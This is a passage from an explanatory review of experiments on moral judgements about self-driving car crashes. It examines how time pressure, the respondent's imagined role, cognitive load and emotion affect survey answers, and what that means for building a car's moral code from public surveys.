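Studies 5 and 6 had no deadlines and varied details of the picture. In Study 5, which had 302 respondents, the passenger sat either in the left front seat, where an American driver would be, or in the back. The picture showed no steering wheel and respondents read that the car drove itself, so the passenger had no control in either seat. Averaged over the three roles, about 20 per cent of respondents chose to kill the pedestrian when the passenger sat in front, and about 35 per cent when the passenger sat in the back. This difference is about as large as the effect of the deadline in Study 1. Frank and colleagues call it an agency bias, because people seem to hold someone in the driver's seat responsible for what the car does.

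In Study 6, the researchers expected respondents to be harder on a pedestrian who crossed at a red light. Respondents were more lenient, with an odds ratio of 0.61 compared with a pedestrian on an ordinary crossing, so a model trained on this study alone would have learned to protect jaywalkers. When the researchers looked at the picture again, they realised that people might have taken the red light to be the car's. For the laboratory study, they drew two red lights for pedestrians and a green one for the car, and the odds of killing the jaywalker were now 3.63 times those of killing a law-abiding pedestrian.

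Study 7, the laboratory study, had 128 participants. Each judged 28 crashes from all three roles, making 84 choices. The crashes varied in the numbers of passengers and pedestrians (one, two or four of each), the presence of children, the car's path and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. One group had 5 seconds per choice and the other had 60. If time ran out, the software skipped the crash and showed it again later.

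Hurry again made people less willing to kill pedestrians (odds ratio 0.71, interval 0.65 to 0.79). Role mattered more than it had online. The odds of choosing to kill the pedestrians were 2.87 times as high when people imagined being a passenger as when they imagined being a pedestrian. The number of lives mattered even more. Having four passengers instead of one multiplied the odds by 4.59, while having four pedestrians instead of one cut them to about a fifth.

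### How hurry could reverse a car's instruction

Suppose a manufacturer surveys people who answer like the observers in Study 4 and programs its cars with the majority's choice. If everyone has time to think, 57.4 per cent want the car to kill the pedestrian and save the adult and child inside. If everyone is hurried, only 34.0 per cent do. When a fraction f of respondents answers in a hurry, the share in favour of killing the pedestrian is

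0.574(1 − f) + 0.340f = 0.574 − 0.234f.

This falls to one half when

f = (0.574 − 0.500) / 0.234 ≈ 0.32.

If 300 of 1,000 respondents are hurried, about 102 of them and 402 of the others choose the pedestrian's death. These 504 votes are a majority, so the car kills the pedestrian. If 350 are hurried, the count is 119 plus 373, or 492, and the car kills its two passengers. Hurrying another 50 people changes about 12 answers and reverses what every car does in this kind of crash. Averaging fitted weights, as Noothigattu and colleagues do, would not prevent this reversal. If everyone in a group had the same weights, the model's decision would reverse when about 31 per cent of respondents were hurried.

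The threshold is only illustrative. Each of the two groups had about 50 people, so the 57.4 per cent figure has a margin of error of roughly 14 percentage points. In the wider population, half or fewer of unhurried people may choose to kill the pedestrian. In the crash from Study 1, most people in both groups chose to kill the passenger, so hurry would make that majority larger but could not reverse the instruction.

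### Dropped respondents and repeated answers

The online survey software let people answer after the timer had run out, so Frank and colleagues removed hurried respondents who took longer than seven seconds and unhurried respondents who took less. They removed 198 of 807 people in Study 1, and 670 of 2,476 (27 per cent) across the first four studies.

These exclusions weaken the random assignment, because the deadline affects how long people take. The exclusions remove slow deciders from the hurried group and quick deciders from the unhurried one. If quick deciders tend to spare pedestrians whatever the deadline, the groups will differ even if the deadline changed nobody's mind. Studies 5 and 6 show some sign of this tendency, since nobody in them had a deadline and people who took longer were more likely to choose the pedestrian's death.

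The exclusions are unlikely to explain the whole effect, though. Suppose 29 per cent of each group in Study 1 originally chose to kill the pedestrian, and each group then lost a quarter of its members. For the hurried group to end up at 21.5 per cent and the unhurried group at 36.5 per cent, about half of the people removed from the hurried group must have chosen the pedestrian's death, compared with only 6 or 7 per cent of those removed from the unhurried group. That would require a very close link between speed and choice. It is more plausible that the exclusions explain part of the effect. Comparing everyone as originally assigned, including those who ignored the timer, would show how large that part was.

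Nobody was excluded from the laboratory study, but its analysis has another weakness. Frank and colleagues report an ordinary logistic regression on 10,752 answers and mention no adjustment for the fact that each person gave 84 of them. A person who is inclined to protect pedestrians will do so again and again, so 84 answers from one person carry less information than one answer each from 84 people. When researchers compare two groups of people, a common approximation is that repeated answers multiply the variance of the estimate by

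1 + (84 − 1)ρ,

where ρ is the correlation between two answers from the same person, beyond what the features of the crashes explain. With a ρ of only 0.1, the variance is 9.3 times as large, and the interval for the effect of hurry widens from 0.65–0.79 to roughly 0.53–0.96. At a ρ of about 0.14 it reaches 1, and the effect is no longer statistically significant.

The true correlation could well be higher. In *Null hypothesis significance testing vs. Bayesian inference using generalized linear mixed models*, Dalla Bona, Spoto and colleagues (2026) gave each participant three self-driving car dilemmas and attributed 63 per cent of the variability in the answers to differences between people. This shows how consistent individuals can be, although the figure cannot be compared directly with ρ, because it is on a different scale and their dilemmas were more alike than the 28 laboratory crashes.

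One laboratory result seems to reflect the problem. Living in the countryside appears to multiply the odds of killing the pedestrian by 3.29, nearly as much as jaywalking does, but a few rural participants with unusual views, each counted 84 times, could produce such a number. The comparison between roles is more reliable because every participant answered in all three.

### Later experiments with deadlines

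Tolmeijer, Arpatzoglou and colleagues (2023), in *Trolleys, crashes, and perception*, ran the closest later test. They assigned 406 people to the same three roles and gave them either 15 seconds or unlimited time for each of eight crashes. Respondents could also state no preference, and did so 18.9 per cent of the time. The paper reports that people with a time limit wanted the car to swerve and spare the pedestrians in 64.4 per cent of their answers, compared with 60.8 per cent for people without one. Frank and colleagues found an effect in the same direction, but this one is small and only just significant (p = 0.047), and the paper again mentions no adjustment for repeated answers from the same person. The time limit was also mild, since people in a pilot test took 15.5 seconds on average without any pressure.

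Dalla Bona and colleagues preregistered their hypotheses and modelled the differences between people. Their 185 participants imagined being the only passenger in a car that could sacrifice them to save three pedestrians. After reading the dilemma, one group had at most 7 seconds to choose, another had to wait at least 60 seconds, and a third could answer whenever they liked. In the first dilemma, 68 per cent of the hurried group chose to sacrifice themselves, compared with 52 per cent of the delayed group and 60 per cent of the group with no time constraint.

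None of these differences was statistically significant, but this is weak evidence that hurry has no effect. The researchers could recruit only enough people for a 60 per cent chance of detecting the effect they expected. Their interval for the effect of hurry, compared with free timing, ranges from roughly halving the odds of self-sacrifice to multiplying them by five. An effect as large as the one in Study 1 is well within that range.

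In *Think Fast*, a student thesis at the University of Edinburgh, Miles had the same people answer with and without a seven-second limit. Under the limit, they were 1.23 times as likely to avoid pedestrians and 1.32 times as likely to keep the car in its lane. The second result suggests that hurry may also strengthen a preference for the default path, although Frank and colleagues found no clear preference of that kind.

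### Does hurry make people less utilitarian?

Frank and colleagues say the deadline shifted people from utilitarian to deontological choices, in line with Greene's dual-process model. Their first two studies cannot show this, because one person dies whichever option the respondent picks, so neither option is utilitarian. Hurry still changed the answers by 15 percentage points in Study 1 and about 11 in Study 2. The researchers call sparing the pedestrian deontological because there is a familiar rule against harming innocent people in the street. But in their introduction they also call refusing to sacrifice the passengers deontological, and a general rule against killing does not favour either victim.

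The studies with two passengers support their interpretation better. Averaged across the three roles in the table, the share of unhurried respondents who would kill the pedestrian rose from about 32 per cent with one passenger (Study 2) to 51 per cent with two (Study 3). Among hurried respondents, it stayed at about 20 per cent. Hurried people seem to have paid little attention to the extra life, as the dual-process model predicts. However, the researchers recruited the two samples separately and did not report testing whether the deadline changed the effect of the second passenger.

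Crashes with more people on the road than in the car would help to separate the explanations, because sparing the pedestrians is then also the utilitarian choice. Hurried people should spare the larger group less often if hurry mainly makes them ignore numbers, and more often if it mainly makes them fall back on protecting pedestrians. The laboratory study included such crashes, but the published analysis gives only one effect of hurry for all 28 crashes. Dalla Bona and colleagues used three dilemmas of this kind, and in each one the hurried group made the utilitarian choice most often, though the differences could be due to chance. So far the evidence fits a rule of thumb about pedestrians at least as well as a general loss of utilitarian reasoning.

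Frank and colleagues interpret the gap between 4.3 and 60.0 per cent as a sign of the cognitive load that the dilemma places on people, although they gave nobody a second task and neither varied nor measured emotion. Respondents who had five seconds may not have taken in the whole picture, which is different from having their working memory occupied, as happened in the experiment they cite by Greene's group.

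It is also unclear whether the hurried answer is worse. Frank says in Aarhus BSS's *Is AI ready to make life and death decisions?*, an article from his university, that people's intuitive choices may not be the ones they would ultimately settle on. Yet Germany's ethics commission, which had plenty of time, also protected pedestrians. It held that a car must not sacrifice them, or anyone else who creates no traffic risk, to save people who do, such as its passengers. A person who thinks of a rule in two seconds may still endorse it after an hour. Researchers could test this by showing hurried respondents their answers and letting them reconsider, but each person in these studies had only one of the two deadlines.

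### The passenger's view and the pedestrian's

The case for calling personal perspective a bias is simpler. Considered judgements are supposed to be free of personal stakes, and the car cannot satisfy everyone if each person wants it to save whoever they imagine being.

Mayer, Bell and Buchner (2021), in *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas*, give the best evidence that people's roles affect their choices. They ran four online experiments in Germany with 1,390 people, who had 15 seconds for each crash scenario. The first two experiments set one passenger against one, two, five or ten pedestrians, and the other two set one pedestrian against the same numbers of passengers. In every experiment, people in the pedestrian's role were the most willing to sacrifice the passengers, and people in the passenger's role were the least willing.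 The gap persisted even at ten lives against one. The analysis seems to treat each person's 15 or 16 answers as independent, but this hardly matters because the differences are so large and so consistent across the four samples.

Most people in the passenger's role said they would sacrifice themselves to save two or more pedestrians. To test whether respondents were only trying to look unselfish, Mayer and colleagues ran a fifth experiment using indirect questioning, which hides each individual's answer from the researchers. They found no evidence that this was the case.

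Other results on perspective are less consistent. Tolmeijer and colleagues found no significant difference between the three roles. In Frank and colleagues' online studies, the roles differed significantly only when people were hurried. The unhurried respondents in Study 3 reversed the expected order, with 60 per cent of those in the pedestrian's role choosing the pedestrian's death, compared with 50 per cent of those in the passenger's role. A sentence that begins "imagine that you are" may not be enough to make every reader adopt that point of view.

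Observers are not necessarily neutral either. Online, they answered much like people in the passenger's role, which Frank and colleagues suggest is because most respondents often travelled by car. If so, a representative American sample would over-represent the passenger's view even if nobody mentioned roles. In the laboratory, observers' answers fell between those of passengers and pedestrians. They were closer to the pedestrians' answers in Mayer and colleagues' first two experiments, where several pedestrians could be at risk, and closer to the passengers' in the last one, which had several passengers. Concern for the larger group explains this better than a habit of thinking like a driver.

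People can also rate the same car differently depending on whether they are judging its morality or considering buying it. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015), in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, reported six surveys of Americans on the website Mechanical Turk. In one, 267 people divided 100 points between ways of programming a car. A car that would kill its passenger to save ten people received a median of 50 points for morality and 50 as a car for others to have, but 33 as a car to buy. People approve of self-sacrificing cars and would like others to drive them, but would rather ride in a car that protects its passengers. The researchers call this a social dilemma, in which everyone would be better off if all cooperated, but each person is tempted to leave it to others.

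Regulation is the usual remedy for such a dilemma, but respondents disliked it. In one survey, their median likelihood of buying a self-driving car, on a 100-point scale, was 21 with a government rule that cars must minimise deaths and 59 without it. Bonnefon and colleagues warn that such a rule could cause more deaths than it prevents if it delays the adoption of cars that are safer overall. They add that these were early reactions to a new issue and might not last.

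Anyone building a moral code from surveys faces a difficult choice about which of these answers to use. The same people can favour a car that minimises deaths when asked what is moral and one that protects its owner when asked what they would buy. The wording and presentation of the moral question matter too. Only 23 per cent of Bonnefon and colleagues' respondents approved of sacrificing the passenger to save one pedestrian, while a clear majority of Frank and colleagues' respondents chose to do so, including those in the passenger's role. The surveys differed in several ways, so it is hard to tell what produced this gap, but the gap is larger than any effect of hurry in Study 1.

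Martin, Kusev and van Schaik, in *Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that the social dilemma arises because Bonnefon and colleagues showed people only the passenger's perspective. They gave 300 people an imaginary £50,000 to divide between a car that would swerve, killing its passenger, and one that would stay on course and kill ten pedestrians. People who read that they were the passenger put about £20,000 into the swerving car and £30,000 into the other. People who read that they could be either the passenger or one of the pedestrians put about £40,000 into the swerving car and £10,000 into the other. A second experiment gave similar results.

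Martin and colleagues describe the two roles as equally likely, which would make the choice impartial, but the scenario gave no odds. A reader could reasonably assume a better chance of being one of ten pedestrians than of being the only passenger, and a selfish person would then prefer the swerving car as well. Martin and colleagues raise much the same objection to *Veil-Of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good* (Huang, Greene and Bazerman, 2019). In that paper, people who were asked to reason as if they did not know which of the people affected they would be made more utilitarian choices, including about policy for self-driving cars. Huang and colleagues attribute this to impartial thinking, but Martin and colleagues point out that participants were told they would have nine chances in ten of surviving if the car swerved, so a selfish person would also have wanted it to swerve.

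### Who sets the conditions

Frank and colleagues recommend a standardised survey that would give equal weight to everyone the car's decision directly affects and have all respondents answer in the same mode. The first recommendation does not specify whether, in a crash involving one passenger and ten pedestrians, the two sides count equally or all eleven people do. Hurry still affects the results when the passenger and pedestrian roles are weighted equally. With that weighting, the laboratory participants chose to kill the pedestrians in 50.5 per cent of unhurried answers and 43.5 per cent of hurried ones.

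The second recommendation makes the answers comparable without saying which mode is better. Based on Frank and colleagues' data, a manufacturer who limited thinking time to get norm-driven answers would build a car more willing to kill its passengers, the kind of car that Bonnefon and colleagues' respondents were reluctant to buy. A manufacturer who wanted public backing for a car that protects its passengers would do better to allow plenty of time and ask everyone to imagine sitting inside. In the same 28 laboratory crash scenarios, unhurried participants in the passenger's role chose to kill the pedestrians 58 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent for hurried participants in the pedestrian's role.

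## Cognitive load and the digit experiment of 2008

Frank and colleagues took their evidence on cognitive load from *Cognitive Load Selectively Interferes with Utilitarian Moral Judgment* by Greene, Morelli and colleagues (2008). In that experiment, 82 people judged dilemmas while watching a stream of digits for the number 5. The load slowed some of their answers but did not significantly change what they chose.

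### Slower answers, the same choices

Brain-scan studies had linked utilitarian judgements to regions involved in controlled reasoning, but this correlation did not show that the reasoning produced the judgements. Greene and colleagues therefore tried to disrupt the reasoning. Each dilemma appeared on a screen one character at a time, with digits scrolling past underneath. Participants judged whether a harmful act was acceptable, and in the load condition they also had to press a key whenever they saw a 5.

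The dilemmas were hard. In the "crying baby" case, enemy soldiers will find a group of people in hiding unless a parent smothers a crying baby. About 60 per cent of people choose to smother the baby, according to Scientific American's *Between a Rock and a Hard Place*.

The dual-process model predicts that the load of a second task will make utilitarian judgements slower, rarer or both, and will not affect deontological ones. In Greene and colleagues' experiment, load added about 0.75 seconds to the average utilitarian judgement and had no effect on the speed of deontological ones, as Tinghög, Andersson and colleagues (2016) recount in *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making*. But people approved of the harmful acts about as often with load as without it. Greene and colleagues write in their abstract that load "selectively interferes with utilitarian judgment" and do not mention that the judgements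 stayed the same, so someone who read only the abstract could easily conclude that load had changed what people judged to be right.

Greene and colleagues suggested that participants were determined to push through the distraction. Scientific American points out that this explanation works only if participants already knew they wanted to reach a utilitarian judgement. The same article offers another explanation for the delay, which is that utilitarian judgements often depend on numbers, and so did the second task. People who were watching for 5s may have gone back to check how many lives were at stake, which they had no reason to do if they were going to refuse anyway. A task with letters or colours would have avoided this problem.

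The delay may also reflect indecision more than a separate reasoning process. In *Use of a Rasch model to predict response times to utilitarian moral dilemmas*, Baron and colleagues treat a dilemma like an item in an ability test. Dilemmas differ in how hard it is to give the utilitarian answer, people differ in how inclined they are to give it, and answers are slowest when difficulty and inclination are evenly matched. In the footbridge case, most people refuse to push, so those who would push tend to be close to undecided and take longer. On dilemmas that split people evenly, Baron and colleagues found no difference in speed between the two answers.

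A moral code fitted to people's answers contains no record of how long the answers took. In the voting system of Noothigattu and colleagues, a voter's weights depend only on the outcomes the voter picked. If every visitor to the Moral Machine had been watching for the digit 5 while answering, and the only effect was a delay of 0.75 seconds, the weights and every decision the car made would be the same. The delay would matter in a survey with a deadline. Someone who needs 5.5 seconds instead of 4.75 will miss a five-second deadline, and if load slows only utilitarian answers, the survey will lose more of those than of the others.

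None of this proves that load leaves choices alone, because 82 people are too few to rule out a modest change.

### Larger samples and mixed results

Tinghög and colleagues ran a much larger test in Sweden, Austria and the United States. About 1,400 people judged whether a harmful act was morally right in four dilemmas, including the switch and footbridge cases. Roughly 1,100 of them took part in an experiment on time, in which judgements under time pressure did not differ significantly from those after an enforced delay. Even if each person had given one answer instead of four, the difference between two groups of 550 would have a margin of error of about six percentage points. The experiment would therefore very likely have detected a shift of 15 points, the size of the deadline's effect in Frank and colleagues' first study of self-driving cars.

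The remaining participants, roughly 310, judged the dilemmas with or without a demanding second task. Cognitive load had no significant effect either, but with a sample this size the margin of error could be as large as 11 points. In *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, Quinlan and Cohen (2025) argue that the samples were too large for low statistical power to explain why no significant effects were found. Their argument is fair for the experiment on time but too strong for the one on load.

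Some smaller experiments had found what the model predicts. Suter and Hertwig put 67 people under time pressure or made them wait, and told another 80 either to answer fast or to deliberate. The hurried participants gave more deontological answers to dilemmas like the footbridge case, but not to less personal ones. Trémolière and Bonnefon had people memorise a pattern of dots while deciding whether to kill one person to save either five or 500. Memorising a harder pattern made people less willing to kill one to save five, but made no difference when 500 lives were at stake.

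Trémolière and Bonnefon's result fits the model if saving 500 people is so clearly worthwhile that it takes little thought. But Quinlan and Cohen describe an objection. Whether the sacrifice would save five people or 500 made a difference only under heavy load. If load stopped people from weighing up lives, the number should have mattered less under heavy load than under light load.

Other null results received less attention. *Short-Term Retention, Time Pressure, and Accessibility Tasks* (2010), Houston's master's thesis at Greene's university, Harvard, reported four online experiments with nearly 700 people in total. Houston concluded that the tasks did not affect utilitarian judgements.

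### Caring about outcomes, refusing to harm and refusing to act

A person may refuse to push the man off the footbridge because they care little about the extra lives or because they feel strongly about killing someone by hand. The dual-process model treats these two concerns as independent, as Patil, Zucchelli and colleagues (2020) stress in *Reasoning Supports Utilitarian Resolutions to Moral Dilemmas Across Diverse Measures*, but a standard dilemma records only one answer. A rise in refusals under cognitive load could therefore come from weaker concern for the extra lives or stronger aversion to killing.

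Conway and Gawronski addressed this in 2013 with a method called process dissociation. They added congruent dilemmas, in which the harmful act would do more harm than it prevents, such as killing five people to save one. Someone who cares about outcomes and someone who refuses to harm will both say no to these, but they will disagree in a standard dilemma, where killing one person saves five.

The method assumes that a person follows the outcomes with probability U. When the person does not, he or she refuses to do harm with probability D, and otherwise accepts it. The chance of refusing is then U + (1 − U)D in a congruent dilemma and (1 − U)D in a standard one. Solving for the two unknowns gives

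U = P(refuse, congruent) − P(refuse, standard)

D = P(refuse, standard) / (1 − U).

Suppose that without load people refuse in 80 per cent of congruent dilemmas and 30 per cent of standard ones. Then U = 0.80 − 0.30 = 0.50, and D = 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.60. Now suppose that load raises refusals in the standard dilemmas to 40 per cent. The congruent dilemmas show what has changed, as in these invented figures:

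| Condition | Refuse, standard | Refuse, congruent | U | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No load | 30% | 80% | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Load weakens concern for outcomes | 40% | 73% | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| Load strengthens refusal to harm | 40% | 90% | 0.50 | 0.80 |

A researcher using only standard dilemmas would see the same ten-point shift in both cases. Conway and Gawronski tested 56 students, and those who had to memorise a string of characters had a lower U, as the dual-process model predicts.

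Process dissociation still mixes up refusing to harm with refusing to act, because the person who refuses does nothing in both kinds of dilemma. Gawronski and colleagues therefore developed the CNI model in 2017, which estimates sensitivity to consequences (C), sensitivity to moral norms (N) and a general preference for inaction (I). It uses dilemmas in which a norm requires action as well as dilemmas in which a norm forbids it. *Does Cognitive Load Influence Moral Judgments?* (Zheng, Wang and Tian, 2025) reports that Gawronski and colleagues found that load affected the preference for inaction but not sensitivity to consequences. Since the utilitarian choice in a standard dilemma usually requires action, earlier researchers may have mistaken a change in people's willingness to act for a change in how much they cared about saving lives.

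The effect of cognitive load on a car trained on Moral Machine answers would depend on which preference the load changed. If load made visitors more reluctant to swerve, the voting system would treat the change as noise, as it does any preference about swerving. All its weights would shrink by roughly the same proportion, and the car would choose much as before. If load made visitors care less about how many people died, the weight on each additional death would shrink relative to the weights on age or legality, and the car would sometimes save a smaller group that it would otherwise have sacrificed.

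### When load made people more utilitarian

Zheng and colleagues compared acting with standing by. In the action version of their trolley dilemma, respondents decide whether to divert the trolley from five workers towards one. In the omission version, a friend is about to divert it and respondents decide whether to stop him, so the utilitarian choice is to do nothing. The researchers analysed the answers of 97 students, who decided on four such dilemmas in both versions while remembering either an easy or a hard pattern of dots.

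In the action dilemmas, students with the hard pattern made the utilitarian choice 71 per cent of the time, compared with 57 per cent for those with the easy one. This is the opposite of what Greene's model predicts. In the omission dilemmas the figures were 70 and 75 per cent, not a significant difference. Zheng and colleagues suggest that people with attention to spare hold back because they think about their own responsibility for the death they would cause, and that load interrupts this thought.

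The 14-point increase is uncertain. Its 95 per cent confidence interval, calculated from the published averages and spreads, runs from almost nothing to about 27 points. The two versions also differ in more than whether respondents have to act, because stopping the friend requires using force against him. But load had a similar effect in a second experiment with 98 students, in which saving the larger group meant sacrificing a member of the respondent's own family. The share who made the sacrifice rose from 34 to 50 per cent under load, whether or not they had to act themselves. The increase appeared when respondents imagined being a railway employee or a hospital guard, but not when they imagined commanding a military base or leading an expedition.

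Białek and De Neys (2017), in *Dual processes and moral conflict*, had used the same four scenarios and a very similar dot task with people from the United States and Canada, and found that the harder pattern made utilitarian choices less common. So the direction of the effect can change even when the scenarios and the load task stay nearly the same. Two possible reasons are the respondents' nationality and the addition of the omission versions, but no experiment has separated them.

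### Utilitarian answers that come first

Białek and De Neys mainly wanted to know whether people who give the deontological answer notice the case for the utilitarian one. They compared standard dilemmas with versions in which the sacrifice would kill more people than it saved, and asked respondents how confident they were in their answers. People were less confident when they refused to sacrifice one person for five than when they refused to sacrifice five for one, so they seem to have felt that saving more lives was a reason to make the sacrifice. A demanding memory task did not remove this difference. Białek and De Neys conclude that people grasp the utilitarian side of a dilemma intuitively, and propose a hybrid model in which fast thinking produces both a deontological and a utilitarian response.

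Bago and De Neys tested the idea in 2019 by asking participants to answer each dilemma twice, first with whatever response came to mind and then again after reflecting. Quinlan and Cohen report that about 74 per cent of the pairs of answers were utilitarian both times, 10 per cent were deontological both times, and 11 per cent changed from deontological to utilitarian. The remaining 5 per cent or so changed the other way. Utilitarian answers therefore made up about 79 per cent of first responses and 85 per cent of second ones.

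The net change of six points is in the direction Greene's model predicts, but most utilitarian answers did not need reflection. About seven in eight of the people whose final answer was utilitarian had started with that answer. Some may have repeated their first answer just to be consistent, which would make reflection look less influential than it is. The comparison is still useful for building a moral code because it shows which answers people keep when they can reconsider.

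### Sixty-eight studies together

*The effect of cognitive load, ego depletion, induction and time restriction* (Rehren, 2024) combined 68 studies with 14,003 participants. Some studies used cognitive load or time limits, while others tired people before they judged (ego depletion) or encouraged them to think carefully or to trust their intuition (induction). Rehren expressed every result as Hedges' g, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. A positive g means people made more utilitarian judgements when they were better able, or more encouraged, to reflect.

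The combined estimate was g = 0.06, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.00 to 0.12 (p = 0.057). On a question that divides people evenly, an effect of that size would change the share of people giving one answer from 50 to roughly 53 per cent, or to about 55 per cent at the top of the interval.

Even this may be too high, because journals are more likely to publish striking results. Estimates from small studies vary more than those from large ones, so some should be negative by chance, but Rehren found hardly any small published studies with negative effects. One correction, trim-and-fill, adds imaginary studies until the results are symmetrical. It added 17 and changed the estimate to −0.02 (−0.09 to 0.05). Another method, PET-PEESE, gave −0.11 (−0.20 to −0.02), which would mean that reflection makes people less utilitarian. Rehren does not rely on this figure, since the method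 tends to overcorrect, and reads it as a sign that there may be no overall effect. The unpublished studies in the collection, including Houston's, also averaged slightly below zero.

Individual effects can be large even when their average is near zero. Rehren attributes 81 per cent of the variation in the results to real differences between comparisons within the same study, and only 2 per cent to differences between studies. A rough calculation that assumes an average-sized sample for every comparison suggests that the true effects have a standard deviation of between 0.25 and 0.3. If so, shifts of about ten percentage points in either direction would be common on an evenly divided question. These shifts would mostly cancel out across many dilemmas, but they could still affect a car's response to an individual crash.

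Rehren checked whether the predicted effect was stronger under certain conditions. Greene and colleagues had recommended testing the model only on personal dilemmas like the footbridge case, but studies that did so had an average effect of 0.03. None of the four methods had a significant effect alone. Studies that combined several methods, which should disrupt or encourage reflection most, had an average effect of −0.09. The effect was larger among students and in European samples (0.15 in both), which the dual-process model gives no reason to expect.

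The meta-analysis covers judgements about whether an act is right, acceptable or something one should do. Rehren left out studies that asked people what they would do or which outcome they preferred, including Zheng and colleagues' experiments, which asked "Would you…?" This makes the results an imperfect guide to the Moral Machine. The site's question is what the car should do, but researchers treat visitors' clicks as preferences between outcomes. People may be more or less consistent about what they consider acceptable than about which picture they click on. Nobody has done a similar meta-analysis of how cognitive load affects preferences.

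### The case for the dual-process model

Patil and colleagues make the best case that reasoning supports utilitarian choices. They acknowledge that experiments with load and time limits give inconsistent results, and list about as many results that support the model as contradict it. They measured how well and how willingly people reason instead of disrupting their reasoning. Across eight studies with 4,204 participants, people who reasoned better and more reflectively made more utilitarian choices. Process dissociation linked reasoning to concern for outcomes and not to a weaker aversion to harm, so it is unlikely that good reasoners make these choices simply because they mind harm less.

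Defenders of the model can also argue that a load task may not use up enough attention to stop people from reasoning. Rehren's data give this some support. In studies where a check showed that the method had worked, the average effect was 0.11 (0.01 to 0.21), but this was not significantly larger than in the other studies. Rehren also points out that if the methods do not work, the experiments that seemed to confirm the model cannot count as evidence for it either.

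Differences between people also cannot show how load affects any one person. Good reasoners may have had different educations or thought about such dilemmas before. An obvious test is to make people more reflective and see whether their judgements change. Paxton and colleagues reported in 2012 that people made more utilitarian judgements after working through puzzles whose intuitive answers are wrong. FORRT's *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, an entry in a register of replications, lists two attempts to replicate this result, both of which failed.

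If Patil and colleagues are right, who answers a survey may matter more than how distracted they are. A website that attracts unusually reflective people would collect more utilitarian answers than the public would give, even if no visitor was distracted.

### Choices labelled by the theory

Quinlan and Cohen argue that researchers have never properly tested the dual-process model, because they use the model itself to label people's answers. Researchers count anyone who diverts the trolley as a utilitarian reasoner and anyone who does not as a deontological one. Quinlan and Cohen say researchers can infer the reasoning from the choice only if they assume that people use no other kind of reasoning, that each kind always leads to the same choice, and that nobody makes mistakes. If half of a group diverts the trolley, half the group may be utilitarians, or everyone may have chosen at random.

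They extend the criticism to process dissociation and the CNI model. With both, researchers must decide beforehand which answer counts as utilitarian, and they then treat every departure from it as a lack of concern for outcomes, when it might be a failed attempt to act on that concern. The values of U and D in the invented example above would mean little if some people had misread the dilemma.

Greene's reply to earlier critics suggests one response to Quinlan and Cohen's view that his theory is unfalsifiable. He calls judgements "characteristically" utilitarian or deontological because of what they approve or forbid, so the label need not describe how a person reached them. The theory can then predict that disrupting controlled reasoning makes one of these kinds of answer less common, without requiring every utilitarian answer to come from careful thought. Random mistakes would make this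 effect harder to detect, but not impossible. Rehren's results show that the prediction can do badly, which is difficult to reconcile with the charge of unfalsifiability. Quinlan and Cohen's complaint that defenders can always blame a failed prediction on the load task is stronger.

Quinlan and Cohen prefer a theory, which Cohen helped to develop, that people compare the values they place on the two options and gather evidence until one seems better. Choices are slow and inconsistent when the values are close. They do not work out how load would affect this process, but it might make the comparison noisier, which would move answers towards an even split. If a tenth of respondents chose at random, 80 per cent support for an option would fall to 77 per cent, and 20 per cent support would rise to 23. Load would then appear to make people less utilitarian in the switch case, where most people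 divert the trolley, and more utilitarian in the footbridge case, where most refuse to push. The average effect in Rehren's data was indeed smaller for personal dilemmas than for impersonal ones, but the difference was not significant.

A survey designer can measure whether cognitive load changes the share of people who choose an option without knowing why it does, but needs to know why in order to correct for it. Adding weight to lives saved, on the theory that distracted people undervalue them, would be a mistake if load had instead made people reluctant to act or careless.

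### Size and direction

The average effect of load on moral judgements is probably small. The top of Rehren's interval, taken as a cautious guess, implies that load would move answers to an evenly divided question by about five percentage points if every respondent were distracted, and by less than two if only a third were. A shift of that size could not overturn a clear majority, but it is close to the three answers in a hundred that would have to change to erase the Moral Machine's weak preference for inaction.

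A designer has no good reason to assume that cognitive load shifts moral judgments in a particular direction. Load has made people less utilitarian in some experiments, more utilitarian in others and only slower in the best-known one. Assuming the size of the effect is also risky when a machine's moral guidelines depend on a few particular dilemmas, since a shift like the 14-point one in Zheng and colleagues' action dilemmas could reverse a close result.

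Survey designers can measure the effect instead of guessing, by giving a random half of respondents a second task while they answer the dilemmas and the question that the machine's rule will depend on. If everyone answers once, detecting a five-percentage-point shift on an evenly divided question, with the usual 80 per cent chance of success, takes about 1,570 people in each half. That is more than any of Rehren's 68 studies had, but a tiny fraction of the Moral Machine's visitors.

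## Emotion, the footbridge case and the brain-scan studies

The other influence in Frank and colleagues' warning is emotional engagement. The source usually cited for it is *An fMRI Investigation of Emotional Engagement in Moral Judgment* (Greene, Sommerville and colleagues, 2001), a brain-scan study that looked for signs that trolley dilemmas like the footbridge case arouse more emotion than those like the switch case. The results were consistent with this idea but could not show that emotion makes people refuse to push the man. Studies of patients with brain damage have since provided better evidence that it does.

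Psychologists call an emotion integral when the dilemma itself arouses it, and incidental when it comes from something else, such as a film the person has just watched. There is much stronger evidence that integral emotion affects moral choices than that incidental emotion does.

### Sixty dilemmas in a scanner

Philosophers had looked for a principle that would separate the switch case from the footbridge case. One candidate is that pushing the man uses him as a means of saving the others, whereas turning the trolley does not use the person on the side track. Greene and colleagues point to a variant in which the side track loops back to the main line, so that the trolley would still reach the five if the one person's body did not stop it. Turning the trolley now uses that person too, but most people still accept it. Greene and colleagues therefore looked for a psychological explanation.

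Brain-scan data are too noisy for comparing just two cases, so the researchers needed a set of dilemmas resembling each. They classed a moral dilemma as personal if the action could be expected to cause serious bodily harm to a particular person or group, and if the harm did not come from deflecting an existing threat onto someone else. All other moral dilemmas were impersonal. Pushing the man is personal, and so is throwing people off a sinking lifeboat. Pulling the lever is impersonal because it only deflects a threat. Keeping the money from a lost wallet and voting for a policy expected to cause more deaths than its alternatives are also impersonal. The full set of 60 dilemmas included some choices with no moral content, such as whether to travel by bus or train.

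In each of two experiments, nine students lay in a scanner and judged whether the proposed actions were appropriate. Personal dilemmas produced more activity than the others in parts of the brain that earlier studies had associated with emotion, including the medial frontal gyrus and the posterior cingulate gyrus. They produced less activity in areas associated with working memory. The second experiment gave nearly the same results, except in one of the working-memory areas.

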